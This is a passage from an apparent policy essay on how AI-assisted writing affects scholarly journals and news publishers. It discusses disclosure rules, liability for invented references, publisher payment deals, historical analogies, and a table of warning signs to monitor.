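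Scientific journals have more experience with disclosure, and it is discouraging. Major publishers have required authors to declare their use of AI since about 2023. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) measured AI-assisted writing across journals. The Network Law Review reports that a large study of this question found a sharp rise in AI-assisted writing, with no significant difference between journals with and without AI policies. This does not prove that the policies are useless, since most of them allow AI and only require authors to disclose it. But disclosure rules evidently do little to reduce AI-assisted writing.

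The rules also differ between journals. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), which describes a panel of editors, reports that the medical journal *JAMA* asked authors to name the model and give the prompt they used, while the *Annals of Statistics* had no specific AI policy. Chakravorti and colleagues found that when conferences leave their rules vague, individual researchers have to interpret and enforce them, and junior researchers bear most of the burden.

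Liability works best against people who meant to deceive. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) points out that authors who submit an invented reference often did not know it was there, and the statements that journals make them sign do not cover such cases. arXiv's one-year ban does cover them, because it punishes authors for failing to check, whatever their intent. The 1912 ban on false claims about medicines was weaker because it required proof of intent.

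More hopefully, the history of patent medicines also shows that labels can help people choose. The 1906 law made manufacturers list opiates and alcohol, so a mother could avoid them when she bought syrup for her baby. A "Made with AI" label is less useful because it doesn't identify which sentences, if any, are wrong.

The most serious objection to liability is that it protects whoever can use the courts, as seditious libel law protected the English government. A company facing large penalties for any wrong medical answer might also stop its chatbot from discussing medicine at all, even with people who have no doctor. A narrower rule could require AI companies to correct wrong answers. They keep records of many conversations, so they could tell users when an answer about a drug turned out to be wrong, but they would have to search private conversations to do so.

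### Payments to publishers

New sources of knowledge often depend on the institutions they replace. Wikipedia needed journals and newspapers to cite, and chatbots rely on reporters' work. Paying publishers for their articles would keep reporters at work while another arrangement develops. Some AI companies already do this. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

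Governments have also tried to force technology companies to pay publishers. Under a 2021 Australian law, the government can make large platforms bargain with news publishers, and the threat of this led to deals reportedly worth about A$200 million a year. But Meta later said it would not renew its deals, and when Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August 2023. Publishers can rely on such payments only while the companies paying them need their work. Chatbot companies probably need fresh reporting more than social networks do, but they may not need any particular local paper, so the money tends to go to large publishers, and little of it would reach the towns that lost their newspapers.

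Whoever pays a newspaper gains influence over it, as patent medicine makers did through their advertising contracts. A newspaper that got a sixth of its income from an AI company might hesitate to investigate that company. A levy on all AI companies, paid out by an independent body under a fixed formula, would reduce this risk, although politicians could interfere with the formula.

Others think it is a mistake to support the old institutions at all. The editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, interviewed in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), now thinks that asking how to adjust peer review is "the wrong question" and that researchers should design a system from scratch. Crooked Timber's *Academic publishing as a public good* (2026) favors journals that academics run themselves without commercial aims. Some already exist, but they still have to pay for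 copyediting and a website, and the academics do much of the work. Neither proposal would be ready soon, which is an argument for supporting the old institutions temporarily. But that support could become permanent and remove any reason to build a replacement.

### The case for leaving matters alone

Dewar's advice to regulate lightly and experiment still has defenders, who can cite good examples from this history. No law made American newspapers independent of the political parties, and Wikipedia's volunteers wrote their own rules. The Index, by contrast, probably damaged Italian scholarship and lasted for four centuries.

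A flood of submissions may also do less harm to readers than to referees. The economist Joshua Gans describes Scott Cunningham's argument that journals have a fixed amount of space, so when papers become easier to write, journals reject more of them instead of publishing more. But the swamped journal shows that the share of bad papers can grow even when the number published stays fixed. Cunningham doubts that journals will be able to tell good papers from bad, and expects them to raise fees. If he is right, fees would rise even if nobody intervened, and each journal would set them for its own benefit.

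Waiting does the least harm where people can undo a mistake. An editor can retract a bad survey article, and other researchers will have lost some time. Midwife licensing and the delay over AIDS drugs in South Africa involved deaths, which no later correction could reverse, so the case for acting early is stronger in medicine. Where the harm is uncertain, legislators can pass laws that expire unless renewed, as England's Licensing Act did. Parliament could therefore end licensing in 1695 without first agreeing on a replacement.

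### Signs that a gap is opening

Prestige and the average quality of published papers can both hide a decline. Prestige changes slowly, as You and colleagues warn. Average quality can rise while the total amount of good research falls, according to Bichler and Gopal, because good authors may stop submitting. In their model, a journal's approval can also lose its value suddenly. As more bad papers get through, approval is worth less to good authors, some of them leave, and the share of bad papers rises again. Past a certain point, no stable level of good submissions remains. Bichler and Gopal advise editors to track how much bad work they approve and how many good authors still submit.

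The table lists signs that could appear before serious harm does.

| Sign | What it would reveal | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of checking needed, divided by reviewer hours available | Journals are falling behind | Publishers and companies that run submission systems |
| Share of randomly audited papers that fail | Approval means less than it did | Journals, with money from research funders |
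| Good authors who stop submitting | Approval is losing its value | Editors, by following past authors |
| Share of authors posting ten or more papers a year | Writing has become much cheaper than checking | Anyone, from arXiv's public records |
| Invented references in published papers | Authors and referees are not checking | Citation databases |
| Wrong answers to a fixed set of questions, asked daily | Chatbots are misleading readers | Fact-checkers and broadcasters |
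| Chatbot advice that patients followed before an emergency | Medical answers are causing harm | Hospitals, by asking patients on arrival |
| Invented sources in court rulings and government reports | Officials are acting on claims nobody checked | Audit offices and higher courts |

The last sign deserves the most attention because, in the historical cases, false claims did the most damage when officials acted on them. An audit office could easily measure this sign by looking up every reference in a random sample of a government's reports each year.

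Many of these measures need a baseline from before the change. Researchers could attribute the rise in invented references to AI because they knew the rate before ChatGPT. Nobody has a comparable record of what patients did on a search engine's advice in 2020, so hospitals that start asking patients now can at first only compare one year with the next. Companies also hold much of the evidence. Google has data on how often people click through from its summaries, and AI companies can see which medical questions people ask, but outside researchers can study this data only if the companies agree to share it or a law requires them to.

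Whoever collects the figures should decide in advance what level counts as a warning. For example, a group of journals could agree to hire paid reviewers if more than 5% of audited papers failed in two consecutive years. Without such a rule, editors could explain away each bad year, and critics could treat any rise in the failure rate as the start of a collapse.
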